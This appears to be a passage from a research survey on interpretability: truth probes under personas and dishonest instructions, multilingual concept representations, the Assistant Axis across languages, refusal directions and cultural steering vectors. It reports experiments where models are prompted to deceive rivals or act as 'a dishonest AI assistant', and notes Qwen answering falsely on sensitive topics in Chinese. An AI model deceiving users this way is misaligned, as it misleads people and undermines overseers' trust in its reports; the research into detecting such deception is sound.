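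Aliasing also doesn't force a probe to follow the instructed answer. Probes trained on allies alone still had AUROCs of .815 and .969 for the truth in two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the number was. Even in models where such a probe ended up reversed, it had often read the truth perfectly at earlier layers. The training data don't determine what the probe tracks, which can depend on the layer.

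The truth probes in the political-persona study may track what the model would endorse rather than what is true. Kozlowski and colleagues trained them without a persona, when a true statement is normally also one the model would endorse. Lampinen and colleagues addressed a version of this problem by adding opposite-day questions to their training data, where the model is supposed to give the false answer.

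### Frozen and refitted probes

Refitting a probe can also give misleading results. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B fifteen system prompts, each with a different instruction for dealing with rivals. A probe trained on allies' questions under one prompt and then frozen did well on rivals' questions under the other fourteen, with AUROCs from .875 to 1. Probes refitted for each prompt had AUROCs from .080 to 1, which on their own would suggest that some prompts had reversed the model's representation of truth.

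In the most extreme case, the refitted and frozen probes both classified every held-out ally question correctly under one prompt, but on the same set of rival questions the refitted probe scored .080 and the frozen one .986. Both probes used identical hidden states, so the difference has to come from the probes rather than the model. Scores also differed between two prompts that each led the model to deceive rivals about 80% of the time, with the refitted probe scoring .998 for one and .080 for the other.

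*The Truth Was Never Gone* therefore recommends applying one frozen direction in every condition and reporting its results beside those of the refitted probes before treating a difference as a change in the model. But a frozen probe can do much worse than a refitted one. When Jayabahu applied a direction from the game with the stated number to the version with the queues, its AUROC fell as low as .282, while refitted probes reached 1. A frozen probe can fail because the relevant direction is different in the new task, and a refitted one can change because its training data allow several solutions.

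*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, the historical-persona study, reports results from both frozen and refitted probes for its fine-tuned models. The cosine between the original truth direction and the refitted one is about .97 for persona fine-tuning in one analysis and .82 in another, about .58 for emergent misalignment, and .40 for character training. The low cosine for character training helps explain why the two probes gave such different results for it.

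Two probes can have a low cosine even when the representation has not rotated. Suppose every false statement has the state (0,0) and every true one has the state (2,2). A probe with weights (1,0) separates them perfectly, and so does one with weights (0,1), although the two probes are at right angles. Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions and often carry the same distinction along many of them, so refitting a probe may produce a different direction even if the old one still works. A better test of rotation is whether the frozen probe has become worse at ranking statements that are undisputedly true or false.

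### What instructions and context do to truth probes

Asking a model for a judgment can change the direction that a truth probe finds. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Angelos Poulis, Mark Crovella and Evimaria Terzi trained some probes on plain sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and others on the same sentences after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts about cities in Llama 3.1 8B, the two sets of probes were almost at right angles. Probes trained with different wordings of the question pointed in much the same direction, so the difference came from asking for a judgment at all.

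On simple statements and their negations, frozen probes trained on the plain sentences became much less accurate only at certain layers, so the angles alone would have overstated the change.

Asking for a judgment also made the truth directions of different tasks more alike. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly to facts about cities when the prompt contained no question, but with a question its average AUROC on those facts was .96. One possible reason is that the model was now about to give the same kind of answer, such as "yes" or "no", in every task. If so, the similarity between the probes partly reflected that answer rather than truth.

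Poulis and colleagues also found a clear case of aliasing that involves no persona or deception. Probes trained on statements like the one about Paris, and read at layers 4 to 10, almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. An ordinary statement is true when its city and country match, but a true negated statement, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", pairs a city with the wrong country. An early-layer probe that had learned to detect matching pairs would make this error. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled both forms well.

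Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, told models to judge statements either honestly or dishonestly. The dishonest prompt described the model as "a dishonest AI assistant" and asked for an incorrect assessment. On simple affirmative statements, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 97% with the honest prompt to 10% with the dishonest one. Mistral 7B barely followed the dishonest instruction, and its accuracy fell only from 96% to 92%.

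For each instruction, Long and colleagues trained separate probes at the last token before the reply to predict the answer the model had been told to give. The probes did well in every condition, and they infer that the model keeps its factual information and changes its choice of words in later layers. That may be true, but the probes don't establish it, because under the dishonest instruction the required answer is always the reverse of the truth, as in the rival rows of Jayabahu's game. A probe could succeed either by detecting the truth and reversing it or by detecting the planned answer directly.

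Long and colleagues also broke the hidden states into sparse-autoencoder features and averaged these over each dataset. The honest and neutral averages stayed close at every layer, with cosines above .95, but the dishonest average moved away sharply between layers 10 and 16 of Llama. They describe this as a change in the truth axis itself. However, each average combines true and false statements, so it would also move if every state shifted by the same vector. The truth axis changes only if the difference between the states for true and false statements changes.

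Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, do measure a difference for each statement. They instructed four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters to write one text supporting a statement and another refuting it, with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. They took the hidden state just before the first word of each text and subtracted the state for the false text from the state for the true one to get a "truth vector". Then they measured the angle between the vectors with and without the passage.

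In the early layers, the two vectors were nearly at right angles. They came closest in the middle layers, around layer 15 in Llama 3.1 8B, but never coincided. Passages that contradicted what the model knew turned the vector more than passages that agreed with it. In Llama's final layer, a contradicting passage turned the vector about 13 degrees more than an unrelated passage from the same dataset, while an agreeing passage turned it about 10 degrees less.

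However, the angle doesn't depend on which text is true. Let $u$ be the state for the supporting text minus the state for the refuting text. For a true statement the truth vector is $u$, and for a false one it is $-u$. The passage doesn't alter the statement's truth, so the sign is the same with it and without it, and the two signs cancel:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{(\pm u_{\text{with}}) \cdot (\pm u_{\text{without}})}{\|u_{\text{with}}\|\,\|u_{\text{without}}\|} = \frac{u_{\text{with}} \cdot u_{\text{without}}}{\|u_{\text{with}}\|\,\|u_{\text{without}}\|}$$

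Relabelling every true statement as false would not change the angles. They show that context changes how a model represents the instruction to support or refute a claim. This change may or may not involve how the model represents truth.

Irrelevant context can also change a truth probe's reading. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, placed premises before a hypothesis and checked whether the probe's reading changed as it should. Some of their examples came from school science questions. In one, the premise is that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and the hypothesis is about when its days are shortest. The prompt labeled each premise correct or incorrect.

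In Llama 2 7B, a logistic-regression probe trained without premises gave correct answers an average probability of .78 when the prompt called the supporting premises correct, and .59 when it called them incorrect. The probability should be lower in the second case, but irrelevant text also affected the probe. Replacing the premises with random characters changed its readings 1.04 times as much as adding the real premises did, and unrelated premises changed them .90 times as much. Training the probe on examples with premises lowered these ratios to .52 and .58 but did not remove the unwanted sensitivity.

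Schouten and colleagues then moved the premises' hidden states along the probe's direction in Llama 2 13B. When they moved a supporting premise toward "false", the probability that the probe assigned to the hypothesis fell by up to about ten percentage points. This suggests that the model makes some use of the direction when it draws inferences, although the same probe both supplied the direction and measured the effect.

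These findings make control prompts important in studies of personas. A different reading under a Darwin prompt means little if a page of gibberish would have the same effect. The historical-persona study used unrelated facts and other people's biographies as controls. Sturgeon and colleagues report that neither reproduced the protection gap, although the biographies produced a smaller gap in the same direction at layer 30 of Llama. The liberal and conservative prompts control for each other because they differ only in the political identity they name. In the conversation study, the general questions are the control because they follow the same text as the questions about chakras or consciousness.

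### Three persona studies side by side

The historical-persona study concluded that role-play barely changes a model's representation of truth, while the readings in the other two studies reversed. The three studies used quite different measurements to address similar questions.

| | Historical personas | Political personas | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* | Kozlowski and colleagues | Lampinen and colleagues |
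| Content in dispute | Settled falsehoods, such as the aether | Contested political claims and moral stances | Claims about the conversation's own topic |
| Token read | End of the statement | Last token before the reply | The answer, "Yes" or "No" |
| Probe's training data | Plain true and false statements | Uncontroversial statements with no system prompt | General questions, asked normally and on opposite day |
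| Frozen or refitted | Frozen for prompts, both for fine-tuned models | Frozen | Frozen throughout each conversation |
| Reading on disputed content | Small change | Often reversed | Reversed |
| Reading on ordinary facts | True and false still well separated | Accuracy mostly unchanged | Margin roughly unchanged |

The choice of token could explain some of the disagreement. At the end of a statement, the model has read a claim but doesn't yet have to reply. At the last token before the reply, its state already contains information about the answer. At "Yes" or "No", the state can also reflect whether the current speaker would give that answer. Only the two studies with reversed readings measured at these later tokens, where a probe is more likely to pick up the expected answer.

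It seems to matter less whether the statement comes from the user or the model. In the historical-persona study, the statement appeared as a user message. When Sturgeon and colleagues repeated the scoring with the statement as the model's own words, the results did not change significantly. But they still took the probe's reading at the end of the statement, so this doesn't show what a probe would have found just before a reply.

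The difference in content does not fully explain the difference in readings. The claims about chakras are about as settled as those about the aether, yet the readings for the chakra claims reversed. A persona plausibly has more influence on political claims, because training data contains many sincere arguments on both sides of political disputes and relatively few modern defenses of the aether.

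Those two cases differ in how fully the context states the disputed claims. The chakra conversation asserts them at length and in the model's own voice, while a Darwin prompt only implies them. Schouten and colleagues found that in the later layers of OLMo 7B, the instruction-tuned version depended more than the base version on whether the prompt affirmed or denied a premise. They take this to suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even against its own evaluation. If so, a long conversation full of such assertions would have more effect than a biography.

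This does not explain the political personas. Their prompt is a single sentence that asserts nothing about voter fraud or the climate, yet it reversed many readings that a detailed description of Darwin would probably have left unchanged. Either the model's representations of contested claims really are easier to change, or the probe was detecting the reply the model was about to give. Probing the political claims at the end of each statement, and the aether claims just before a reply, would show which matters more.

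The three studies largely agree that little changes on ordinary facts. In the historical-persona study, truths the persona would have accepted averaged .86 on the 0-to-1 scale in the fine-tuned Llama, and falsehoods the persona believed averaged .43. Most of that .43 was already present before fine-tuning.

This agreement counts against two of the four explanations. If the truth direction had rotated far, the frozen probes should have failed on ordinary facts too. A shared shift can't explain the reversals either. In the conversation study, it cancels out of the margin. In the political study, a shift large enough to move liberal claims from nearly certain to improbable should also have made many ordinary truths look false. Scores for all kinds of statement did fall under the historical personas, which suggests a shift, but most of the separation between true and false statements remained.

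The stability of ordinary facts doesn't help decide between the other two explanations. None of these personas had a reason to answer ordinary questions incorrectly, so a probe that tracked the expected answer would have looked just as stable as one that tracked the truth. When the context called for wrong answers, on opposite day, the simple truth probe reversed on basic science as well. A better test would use the persona of a student who is bad at geography and sincerely puts Paris in Australia. If a probe trained on the default assistant still scored "Paris is in France" as true just before the student's wrong answer, it would be tracking something other than what the character is about to say.

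## What changes inside when the language changes

Many persona experiments are weakened by the risk that a probe may pick up the expected answer instead of the truth. Changing the language avoids this problem because asking for a word in Chinese instead of Italian changes the form of the answer but not what it refers to. Researchers can therefore vary the concept and the language independently and check whether the model represents them separately.

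The same three answers are possible here. The language might matter only in the first and last layers, which convert words into internal states and back. It might add the same vector for every concept to states that are otherwise shared across languages. Or each language might have its own arrangement of concepts, with "freedom" closer to "order" in one language than in another.

### Copying a concept from one translation into another

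In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. In one example, the model translates the German word for "book" into Italian in the first run and the French word for "lemon" into Chinese in the second. Each prompt contains five example translations, followed by the new word, and stops where its translation should begin.

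At a single layer, the researchers copied the hidden state at the last token of the first prompt into the same position in the second, then ran the remaining layers as usual. They repeated this at every layer for 200 pairs of prompts.

| Layer of the copied state | Answer | Source of the concept | Source of the output language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | the Chinese word for lemon | second prompt | second prompt |
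| 12 to 16 | "limone", Italian for lemon | second prompt | first prompt |
| 17 to 31 | "libro", Italian for book | first prompt | first prompt |

At the layers in the middle row, the last token already carries the instruction to write Italian but not yet the concept of a book. The later layers then take the concept of a lemon from the French word earlier in the second prompt, and the model outputs the Italian word for "lemon". In this task, the output language reaches the last token before the concept does. Dumas and colleagues cite a parallel study of factual recall by Fierro and colleagues (2025) that found the opposite order, so this order isn't general.

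In a second experiment, Dumas and colleagues changed the concept and kept the language. They copied the states at the word to be translated, at a chosen layer and all later ones. When they started at any layer from 0 to 15, the model wrote the Chinese word for book. From layer 16 on, replacing the concept at the word to be translated came too late, because the concept had already begun to reach the last token.

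### What averaging a concept over languages does

These results leave two explanations open. The model might represent the concept and its language separately, and express the concept in whichever language the prompt requires. Or it might have a German version of "book" and a separate procedure for turning German concepts into Chinese words. With 14 languages, the second explanation requires a procedure for each of the 14 × 13 = 182 ordered pairs, while the first requires only one for each language.

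To choose between them, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for one concept over five prompts. The words to translate were in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. If the state for concept $C$ in language $\ell$ is a concept part plus a language part, $z_C + z_\ell$, then the average over $k$ languages is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

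Averaging leaves the concept unchanged and mixes only the language part. If the model couldn't represent concept and language separately, the average would mix five different representations, and the model should translate it badly.

When the researchers copied the averaged state into the French–Chinese prompt, the model gave the correct Chinese word a higher probability than with a state from a single language. Several larger or newer models improved in the same way, including Aya 23 8B, a model trained specifically to be multilingual. Llama 2 could also write definitions from averaged states, and these were slightly closer to the dictionary's than those it wrote from a single language's state.

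The formula is the uniform shift from the second answer, with a language in place of a persona. But the experiment doesn't show that changing the language does nothing more than add this shift. Each language might also add a remainder specific to the concept, as in the earlier decomposition of persona states. If the five remainders are unrelated, averaging cuts their squared length to a fifth, so the experiment removes most of what would count against a uniform shift.

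The improvement suggests that such remainders exist. Averaging over different prompts in one pair of languages didn't raise the probability, so averaging across languages probably removed something tied to particular languages and not to the wording of particular prompts. Dumas and colleagues tested only simple concepts, not words that lack a counterpart in most languages, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

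### How shared concepts form during training

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, repeated the averaging experiment on 26 copies of EuroLLM 1.7B saved at different points in its training. They used 398 nouns and counted an answer as correct only if the whole word matched, because "organ" and "organizer" can begin with the same token. In one example, the model was translating the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. After they inserted an average for "mill" from other language pairs, it wrote "moulin".

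For most pairs of languages, inserting an average worked at least as well as ordinary translation, even in early copies. So the model doesn't seem to build the shared representation late, out of separate vocabularies. As a control, Körner and colleagues inserted states from prompts that only copied an English word into English. If a purely English representation had come first, these states should have worked clearly earlier than the averages over other languages, but they did not.

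How well a language connects to the shared representation depends on how much of it was in the training data. Inserting an average helped most when the output was English, which made up half of the data for most of training. It helped less for Chinese (3% to 4%) and least for Russian (2% to 3%). The model largely failed to translate into or out of Swahili and Welsh, which were not in its training data. The insertion also worsened results more for rare nouns than for common ones.

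Körner and colleagues also had native speakers check the answers, which revealed a different reason for some of the gains. The French word "avocat" means both "attorney" and "avocado". In ordinary translation, the model sometimes chose "avocado", but it chose "attorney" after the researchers inserted an average of other languages' words for attorney. Similarly, the model had copied the French "tour" into English unchanged, but with the average it wrote "tower". In such cases, the average removed an ambiguity in the French rather than making the model better at translating.

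These examples show what a language-specific remainder can look like. "Avocat" is associated with both lawyers and fruit, unlike the other languages' words for lawyer. This small difference in how concepts relate comes more from the form of the word than from any difference in how French speakers think about lawyers.

### Three stages and the place of English

Findings like these have led to a common three-stage account of multilingual processing. The early layers map the words of the input language into a shared space, the middle layers process concepts in that space, and the last layers map the result into the output language. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, found this pattern in Llama 3 8B using 1,000 sentences in each of five languages. The hidden states for different languages started in separate regions, came together toward the middle layers and separated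 again at the end. Japanese and Korean did not fully join the others.

Researchers dispute whether the middle stage is neutral between languages or closer to English. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler and colleagues (2024) argued early on that it is closer to English. They used the logit lens, which applies a model's final word-prediction step to a state from an earlier layer. In Llama 2, the middle layers yielded the English word before the word in the output language, even when neither language in the task was English. About 89% of Llama 2's training data was English, according to *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025).

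Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, similarly conclude that the models they tested make key decisions in a space shaped by English, whatever the language of the conversation. With sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, words that carry much of the meaning first appeared inside the models in a form close to English, and steering vectors computed in English worked better than ones computed in the language of the text.

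Work on Claude 3.5 Haiku supports a more language-neutral internal space. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how features inside the model activate one another. In an example from Anthropic, which developed the model, it is asked for the opposite of "small" in different languages. Each time, the same features for smallness and for opposites activate a feature for largeness, which later steps turn into a word in the language of the question. Larger models share a greater proportion of their features across languages.

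The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a lens always returns some word from the vocabulary. If English words lie nearest to the shared state for a concept, the lens will return English even if the state contains nothing else specific to English. The stronger claim that the model translates into English along the way would predict characteristic mistakes. For example, a model going from the French "printemps" to Chinese through the English word "spring" should sometimes produce the Chinese word for a metal coil.

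The patching results count somewhat against the stronger claim. Dumas and colleagues excluded English from both their averages and the translations they tested, and the method still worked. In EuroLLM, when the output was Chinese or Russian, states from English words did no better than averages over other languages, and sometimes did worse. But that comparison favors the averages, because each combined dozens of language pairs and the English states came from only one.

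How much a model favors English also depends on its training data. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* cites earlier findings that models trained mainly on Japanese default to Japanese in their middle layers. It also cites an estimate that English accounts for about 50% of the readings in Aya 23 and about 70% in Gemma 2 27B. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026), a model received English recordings with English instructions, and 52.6% of the top readings from its middle layers were English words, but 38.5% were still Chinese. The word for music appeared in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian at once, which fits a shared concept near many words better than a translation into any one language.

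### The Assistant Axis in 31 languages

All of this evidence concerns word meanings or fairly simple relations between them. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, asked whether the default assistant is also the same in every language. For each of 31 languages, they built a separate Assistant Axis, which runs from role-play to the default assistant. Their main model was Qwen3 32B.

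They chose 30 of the original roles and 50 of the original questions and had GPT-5.6 Sol translate them. Qwen answered in each language, both in character and as itself, and another model picked out the answers that were fully in character. The English axis from this smaller sample had a cosine similarity of .964 with the published one, so using fewer roles and questions barely changed the axis.

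The axes from two independent English runs had a cosine similarity of .969. Between English and the other 30 languages, the similarity averaged .743, ranging from .378 for Swahili (an angle of about 68 degrees) to .911 for Spanish. Languages with a larger share of the Common Crawl web archive tended to have axes closer to the English one (a correlation of .774). Their axes were also longer, so the assistant was further from the other characters in those languages.

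| Languages, by share of web pages | Mean cosine with English axis | Mean cosine by persona-vector method | Role-play answers fully in character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1% (11 languages) | .846 | .918 | 82% |
| 0.1% to 1% (10 languages) | .777 | .860 | 68% |
| Under 0.1% (9 languages) | .577 | .713 | 38% |

The third column uses a second method of building the direction, closer to the one for persona vectors, which contrasts the assistant with five roles from the far end of the axis. The order of the groups is the same, but every cosine is higher. Some of the difference between languages therefore depends on which roles the assistant is compared with.

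The axes still have much in common. Yoo and colleagues read each axis with a Jacobian lens. In 26 of the 31 languages, the word that best matched the axis was "recommendations" or "policies". The words at the opposite end were mostly Chinese, even on the English axis, and included those for "eternal" and "forever". This is another sign that a model's middle layers needn't favor English throughout.

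A uniform shift can't explain the low cosines, because it cancels out of each axis. Yoo and colleagues also projected each language's default state onto the English axis and found that rarer languages were further from the assistant end. That result is harder to interpret, because a uniform shift from switching to Swahili, for example, could by itself move the Swahili state away from the assistant end.

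The projections do matter for anyone who uses the axis as a safeguard, because English was the only language whose default state was above the minimum used for activation capping. In the other 30 languages, the cap would alter the model's ordinary behavior.

### Noise, translation and word fragments

A low cosine can also result from poor measurement, especially in a language the model knows less well. Yoo and colleagues checked this by repeating the Swahili run, and the two Swahili axes agreed at .886. If the noise in separate runs is unrelated, the cosine one should expect between two measured axes is

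$$\cos_{\text{measured}} \approx \cos_{\text{true}} \cdot \sqrt{r_1 r_2}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the agreements between repeated runs in each language. For English and Swahili, the square root is $\sqrt{.969 \times .886} \approx .93$. Noise could thus lower a perfect match only to about .93. Correcting the measured .378 in this way raises it to about .41, so random noise explains very little of the gap.

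Yoo and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- Qwen stayed in character much less often in rare languages, so fewer answers went into those axes. Using all the answers, in character or not, left the correlation with web pages at .774.
- Languages with a vocabulary close to English had axes closer to the English one, but this link was no longer significant once they accounted for the amount of web text.
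- Models split words in rare languages into more fragments, which could blur an average over tokens. This explained part of the effect. In a joint analysis, the standardized coefficient was .485 for web text and −.429 for fragmentation.

The third result is less certain than the other two because fragmentation predicts the direction of the axis nearly as well as the amount of web text does. Fragmentation did not significantly predict the length of the axis once the amount of web text was included. Two other models showed the same trend, with correlations between the amount of web text and closeness to the English axis of .834 in Gemma 2 27B and .482 in Llama 3.3 70B.

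Translation errors are harder to rule out. GPT-5.6 Sol translated each prompt into all 30 languages in a single call to keep the versions consistent, but no native speakers checked the translations. Repeating a run with the same translations doesn't help, because any errors affect both runs alike.

Excluding Chinese, the axes of the non-English languages have an average cosine of about .75 with the English axis. If English were the center and each language departed from it independently, two of these axes should have a cosine of about .75 × .75, or .56, with each other. The actual average was .785, so the other languages share something that the English axis lacks. This could be a real feature of how Qwen behaves outside English, or it could arise because the English prompts are originals and the same system translated all the others. Prompts written from scratch by Swahili or Hindi speakers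 would help distinguish these explanations.

### Refusal and character traits across languages

Refusal looks more uniform across languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless requests into 13 languages. For each language, they computed a refusal direction by subtracting the model's average internal state on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. These directions were roughly parallel across the languages, including English, in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

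A model can separate harmful from harmless requests less well in one language than in another even when the directions between them are parallel. If the average states for harmful and harmless requests are 4 units apart in English and 1 unit apart in Thai along the same line, the cosine between the two directions is still 1. Wang and colleagues scored how compact and well separated the two groups of states were in each language. In Llama, English scored .50, while German, Thai and Chinese scored .22 to .24. In Gemma, the scores were much closer across languages. Yoruba did not fit the pattern, because it scored fairly high in Llama (.32) even though the models were poorly aligned for safety in that language.

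With rarer languages, the result can depend on which layer is compared. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and studied Qwen2.5 14B. At layer 30, where the English refusal direction came from, the Belarusian direction was close to it and the Bashkir one was almost at right angles to it (a cosine of about −.01). But the Bashkir direction came closest to the English one at layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at layers 20 to 25. A comparison at layer 30 alone would have missed the similarity between Bashkir and English.

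The refusal direction stays parallel across languages while the Assistant Axis varies, but this difference may partly reflect where researchers measured each one. Wang and colleagues read the model's states at the formatting tokens that end the prompt, which are the same in every language. They also dropped harmful requests that the model showed no sign of refusing, which makes the remaining cases more alike. Yoo and colleagues averaged over whole answers, so their axis includes the style of the Swahili or Spanish that the model wrote. Building the Assistant Axis at the formatting tokens would show how much of its variation comes from the model's written answers.

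Evidence on character traits comes mostly from testing whether a vector made in one language works in another. Yoo and colleagues cite a study by Kim and Kang (2026), which found that "evil" vectors transfer better from common languages to rare ones than the reverse. But vectors can transfer without being parallel, as the early persona vectors from OLMo-3 showed.

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, transferred traits by changing the weights. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on English dialogue written to show a trait such as high extraversion, then subtracted the original weights from the new ones. They added the difference to other models built on Llama, including a Korean one, and report that the personality carried over. This suggests that what the model learns about extraversion in English is usable in Korean. It provides little evidence about whether hidden states for extraversion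 point the same way in both languages, because a difference in weights isn't a direction in the space of hidden states.

Steering in a given language also had slightly larger effects with that language's own Assistant Axis than with the English one. Schut and colleagues' vectors, by contrast, worked best when they came from English. The difference may arise because a concept shared across languages is easiest to measure cleanly in the language with the most data, while a character that differs between languages has to be measured in each one.

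### Why words can be shared while the assistant varies

The two bodies of evidence are more compatible than their headline results suggest, because they concern different things. Dumas and colleagues tested whether the word for "lemon" leads to the same concept in French and Korean. Yoo and colleagues tested how the default assistant differs from an average of characters such as aliens, doctors and shamans. A model can share concepts across languages without sharing that difference, much as two people can agree on what "polite" means and differ in how polite they are.

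Two shared directions are enough to see this. Say that one stands for formality and the other for caution, and that both point the same way in every language. Suppose the English assistant is 3 units more formal and 1 unit more cautious than the average character, and the Swahili assistant is 1 unit more formal and 3 units more cautious. Their axes are (3,1) and (1,3), with a cosine of

$$\frac{3 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 3}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}} = .6$$

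The Assistant Axis has turned by about 53 degrees, but only the character has changed, not the space. A low cosine between two assistants is therefore compatible with the view that a persona is a position in a stable space, and it isn't enough to show that a language rearranges the relations between concepts.

Training gives some reason to expect this combination. Texts about lemons describe the same fruit in every language, and translations directly link the words for it. Texts about assistants have no such shared subject. Yoo and colleagues use the persona selection model to suggest that training could produce a somewhat different Assistant in each language if stories about helpful machines differ between languages, or if later training includes far more conversations in English than in Swahili. They could not test this because Qwen3's training data isn't public.

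The Chinese results are the best evidence that a shortage of training data doesn't fully explain the differences between languages. Qwen was probably trained on a great deal of Chinese, since its developer is a Chinese company, and Chinese words shared concepts with other languages in every patching study described here. Yet the Chinese Assistant Axis points in an unusual direction. Its cosine with the English axis was only .621, the lowest of any common language, and its cosine with the rest averaged .509. It was also the longest of all 31 axes, at 28.25 compared with 23.17 for English, which means the assistant is unusually far from the other characters in Chinese.

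Yoo and colleagues suggest that following rules is a larger part of the Chinese assistant's character. They cite findings that Qwen3 models refuse or answer falsely on politically sensitive subjects in Chinese even though they have the relevant knowledge. The Jacobian lens gives this a little support, since "adherence" was among the words at the assistant end of the Chinese axis, but most of the other words had no clear connection to assistants or rules. If the explanation is right, directions for narrower traits such as caution or obedience should be parallel in Qwen's Chinese and English, and the Chinese assistant should be further along some of them. The Chinese axis should also look less unusual in a model such as Llama, whose developer had no reason to train it differently in Chinese.

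## What a cultural prompt activates: facts and customs

When a user asks GPT-4o in Japanese what color a pumpkin is, it answers "orange", but if the user asks about pumpkins in Japan, it answers "green", the usual color there. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın et al., 2025) opens with this example and compares GPT-4o with Japanese speakers learning English, who often say that a pumpkin is green but correctly say orange if the question is about America. GPT-4o evidently has both facts, but asking in Japanese isn't enough to bring out the Japanese one.

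This is expected if models share concepts across languages, because the Japanese word for pumpkin gives a model little indication of which culture's pumpkins the user means.

### Naming a country or only using its language

To measure the difference, Veselovsky and colleagues asked each question in four ways:

| Language of the question | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| English | "Which of the following names is most likely to be my name?" | "I live in Turkey", then the same question |
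| Turkish | The same question in Turkish | Both sentences in Turkish |

The explicit–implicit localization gap is the share of locally correct answers in the top right cell minus the share in the bottom left cell. The questions covered first names, cities, and customs such as food, drink and traditions, for the United States, Turkey, Russia, France and Bangladesh. Each question had two options, one of them American.

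The gap was usually above 10 percentage points. It was smaller in larger models, falling from 35 points in Gemma 2 9B to 22 in the 27B version, and from 37 points in Llama 3.1 8B to 20 in the 70B version. The widest gap was 68 points, for Bengali in Aya 8B, a model built to be multilingual.

The two cells differ in language as well as in whether they name a country, so a model that works better in English would also show a gap. But the gap shrank sharply when Veselovsky and colleagues put one local word, such as "borscht", "ruble" or "Moscow", in front of the question without naming the country. The models then gave many more local answers, so they could evidently handle the languages but had lacked a clear cue.

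Part of the gap arises because about 60% of the benchmark's questions are about names and cities, such as "In which city do I most likely live?", and have no definite answer until the user gives a location. Without one, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the city questions and 32% of the name questions. In Gemma 2 9B, naming the country raised the share of local answers about cities from 42.6% to 100%. On CulturalBench, an existing set of questions about customs, the share rose only from 75.2% to 86.0%. For facts like the color of pumpkins, the gap is therefore probably smaller than the headline figures.

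### Where the two cues take effect

Veselovsky and colleagues then used activation patching on Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers. In one example, an English prompt offers "George" as option 1 and "Sergey" as option 2 for a common local name, and the model chooses 1. The other prompt is a Russian translation with the options labeled A and B. The researchers copied the hidden state at the last token of the Russian prompt into the English run, one layer at a time. Because the labels differ, each possible answer has a different meaning:

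- "1" means that the copied state made no difference.
- "2" means that it made the English run choose the Russian name, but did not bring along the Russian prompt's own label.
- "B" means that it already contained the Russian prompt's finished answer.

Copying states from early layers made little difference, and copying them from late layers carried over the finished answer. Copying from the layers in between made the local option much more likely, an effect that rose sharply at layer 23 and dropped at layer 30. The researchers ran the same test for an explicit cue by copying states from a prompt that named the country into one that didn't. The effect appeared and disappeared at the same layers but was stronger. The language and the country's name therefore seem to influence the answer in the same part of the model, though the language is the weaker cue.

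Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that the model forms a picture of the world by these layers and adapts it to the culture there. The copied state could instead contain something much simpler, such as the choice of "Sergey" or of the second option, which the English run then converts into its own label. Steering can help rule this out, because researchers can take a vector from one set of questions and add it while the model answers a different set.

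### One vector in place of a country's name

Like persona vectors, the steering vectors are differences between average activations, in this case between those for questions that began with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" and those for the same questions without it. The researchers made one vector from English prompts and another from translated ones, then added each at a single layer. The table shows the percentage of local answers. The last two columns show how much each vector closed the gap between using the language and naming the country.

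| Country | Language only | English vector | Translated vector | Country named | Closed by English vector | Closed by translated vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 55.1 | 77.6 | 74.4 | 85.8 | 73% | 63% |
| United States | 59.9 | 74.3 | 74.3 | 89.5 | 49% | 49% |
| Turkey | 56.0 | 69.9 | 70.1 | 91.3 | 39% | 40% |
| France | 59.7 | 64.3 | 67.2 | 89.5 | 15% | 25% |
| Bangladesh | 62.1 | 65.6 | 77.7 | 88.3 | 13% | 60% |

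For Russia, one vector produces most of the change in answers that naming the country does, but for France it produces only a small part. The researchers chose the layer and strength that worked best for each country, so all of these shares may be slightly too high. The shares also measure only the change in answers, not how much of the change in the hidden states one vector accounts for.

Veselovsky and colleagues added the vector at a fairly late layer and only at the tokens the model was generating, so the hidden states for the words of the question did not change. The model still gave more local answers. It can therefore do much of the localizing without changing how it represents "name" or "city" in the question. Naming the country does change the hidden states of the words that follow it, which may account for some of the effect that the vector does not reproduce.

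The vectors also transfer between subjects. A vector made only from questions about first names raised the share of local answers about cities from 42.6% to 66.7%. On questions about food, drink, traditions and laws, it raised the share from 55.7% to 63.5%, slightly more than the English vector made from all four sets of questions. The first-name vector therefore can't encode only the choice of a name like "Sergey". But on CulturalBench it added less than two points, and no other vector added more than about three.

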